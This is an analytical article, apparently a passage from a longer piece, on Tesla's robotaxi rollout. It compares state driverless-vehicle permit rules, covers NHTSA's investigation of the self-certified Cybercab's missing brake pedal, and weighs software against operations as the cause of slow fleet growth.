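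Florida requires less, and Tesla does not have to wait for a state permit there. Under the state's 2019 law, the automated system counts as the car's operator, and no licensed driver has to be on board. The car must be able to stop safely after a failure, and a company selling rides must carry at least $1 million in insurance during trips.

To run driverless cars in Arizona, a company files a statement that they meet federal standards, can obey traffic law and can stop safely if the system fails. It also gives the authorities a plan for how police should deal with the cars. A ride-hailing permit then lets it charge passengers. Arizona cleared Tesla to test with a safety driver in September 2025 and granted the ride-hailing permit two months later. The main step left was Tesla's own declaration that its cars were ready to drive with nobody inside.

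In Nevada, the Department of Motor Vehicles certifies the cars, and the Nevada Transportation Authority issues the permit a company needs to run a paid driverless network. A company with permission to test therefore still needs that permit before it can charge for rides.

California has by far the strictest permit rules. The DMV issues one permit for testing with a driver, another for testing without one and a third for deployment, or public use. The utilities commission must then approve the passenger service, including its passenger safety plan, before the company can charge for driverless rides. Waymo received the first driverless testing permit in October 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco almost five years later, in August 2023. Tesla would have been very unlikely to finish the process by December even if it had applied on the day of the April call.

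### Was a dozen states legally possible?

Tesla could legally have reached a dozen states in 2026 without California. Ten states besides the five in the table have laws that explicitly allow cars to drive without a person on board: Georgia, Tennessee, North Carolina, Nebraska, Utah, Iowa, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Mississippi and Kentucky. With those five, that makes at least 15 states, or 14 without California. Michigan, Colorado and Pennsylvania also have legal routes to driverless service. Tesla would still have had to meet each state's conditions on insurance, registration and passenger transport.

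The law was a much bigger obstacle to the July 2025 goal. Those 14 states have about 116 million residents, a third of the US population, and adding California raises the share only to 46%. To reach half the country by the end of 2025, Tesla would have needed more states and complete coverage of nearly all of them. Musk was right to make the goal conditional on approvals, but he should have known that five months was too short to get them.

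Moravy's point about cities is weaker, because Texas and Florida both bar local governments from making their own rules for automated vehicles. Tesla still has to settle practical matters locally, such as training emergency crews and getting access to airports. These can delay a launch, but they can't explain why the fleet is only a few dozen cars in cities that are already open.

New state laws could make expansion harder. When an analyst asked in July about possible sensor requirements, Moravy called developments in New Jersey "a little bit disheartening". A state that required lidar or radar would shut out Tesla's camera-only cars, however well they drove.

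### How Tesla certified the Cybercab

The Model Y raises no special problem under federal vehicle standards because it has a steering wheel and pedals, which the Cybercab lacks. In the United States, the maker certifies that a car meets every applicable standard. NHTSA doesn't approve the design before the car goes on sale, but it can investigate afterwards. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Tesla certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs this way.

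NHTSA opened its investigation on the day Tesla launched the car. It soon escalated the investigation, issuing a Special Order on 10 September with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. Tesla faced penalties of up to $139 million if it failed to answer fully and truthfully, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026).

The brakes are the clearest difficulty. Under the federal standard, a car's main brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). NHTSA also asked about mirrors and turn signals, which normally cancel when the steering wheel turns back. It also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Removing them afterwards could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

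Lambert expects Tesla to argue that standards written for human drivers don't apply to a car without one. That argument is reasonable for some equipment, such as mirrors, which are useless to a computer. It is much less convincing for the brakes, because the standard explicitly specifies a foot control. NHTSA told Google in 2016 that a self-driving car without a brake pedal would need a change to that standard or an exemption from it.

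NHTSA has now moved to drop the pedal requirement for driverless vehicles, which would still have to meet the same stopping distances in other tests, according to EVwire. This helps Tesla politically, because the agency evidently agrees that the pedal is unnecessary. But it weakens Tesla's legal argument, since NHTSA would have little reason to remove a requirement that didn't apply. NHTSA said in September that "existing standards remain in force" until it finishes rewriting the rules.

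Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer the order, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Rivers reported that the public version of Tesla's answer is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how Tesla justified the missing pedal. Some of the file may contain real trade secrets, but Tesla could have explained its reading of a public regulation without revealing them.

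Amazon's Zoox tried the same route in 2022, when it certified its own robotaxi, which also lacks manual controls, and NHTSA investigated. After about two years of stalemate, Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, which it received in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). The exemption limits Zoox to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla's Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, according to 苏. The same cap would limit Tesla to about 2% of that capacity.

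The dispute has therefore threatened Tesla's plans for 2027 more than it has slowed expansion in 2026. When asked in July whether Tesla needed anything else from the federal government to increase Cybercab numbers, Moravy said the short answer was no. Tesla launched the car without an exemption and took it to Dallas while the investigation was open. The roughly 1,000 Cybercabs it had in Texas by December would have been within the number allowed under one year's exemption.

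A finding against Tesla could still be very disruptive. Texas, its largest market, requires driverless cars to meet federal standards or have an exemption, so Tesla might have to fall back on Model Ys there. Tesla's shares fell nearly 6% on the day NHTSA announced the investigation, wiping out the previous day's gains, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Separating the causes

Tesla's record in Texas is the strongest evidence that permits were not the main problem. When the Austin service opened in June 2025, no state rule required a monitor in the car or limited the size of the fleet. Tesla still kept a monitor in every car for seven months, and after 13 months its driverless fleet was still in the dozens. Florida also required no special permit, yet Tesla missed its June 2026 date for all three cities there. In October 2025, Musk said Tesla would put safety drivers in new markets even where regulators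 didn't ask for them.

Waymo's record also shows that state law left room for a much larger driverless service than Tesla's. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, and Tesla has yet to start a service in Arizona. Waymo also began driverless operations in San Antonio nine months before Tesla, and it completed California's long series of permits, which Tesla had not started.

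Comparing Tesla with Waymo doesn't show whether software or operations held Tesla back. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and has had years to build depots, train staff and improve its software. It also uses lidar and detailed maps. If Tesla had opened as many depots as Waymo in 2025, it might have grown much faster, or it might have had no cars safe enough to put in them.

Tesla's use of monitors is better evidence about software. The cars need depots and cleaners with or without a monitor aboard, so a shortage of either would not have been a reason to keep monitors. Tesla most likely kept them because it didn't yet trust the software to drive alone, or couldn't yet show that such trust was justified. Musk also admitted that freezing was the "single biggest thing" holding the service back. Together, these make software the most probable main cause of the slow expansion up to the summer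 of 2026.

Operations seem to have become more important since then. In late October Tesla had more than 300 Cybercabs in Austin but only 34 cars of any kind in Houston. Both cities are in Texas, so state law was the same, and a general weakness in the software should have limited both fleets. Austin has Tesla's factory and its longest-running service, which probably make it easier to charge, repair and rescue cars there. But the fleet counts are also consistent with Tesla keeping the Houston fleet small because it had not finished checking the local roads.

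The growth in Austin is just as hard to interpret. 苏 reports that Musk said in October that the Cybercab fleet there had grown tenfold in about a month. The rules had not changed, so the cause must lie mostly within Tesla. But the company was introducing a new car, improving its software and gaining experience at the same time. Figures on how often cars get stuck per thousand miles and how many cars each remote worker supports would help separate these effects, but Tesla has published neither.

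Phoenix should help show whether permits are limiting expansion, because Tesla has held its Arizona ride-hailing permit for more than a year and promised service in Phoenix by June 2026. If Tesla opens there with a large zone but only a few cars, as it did in Houston, permits will again be a poor explanation for the size of the fleet.
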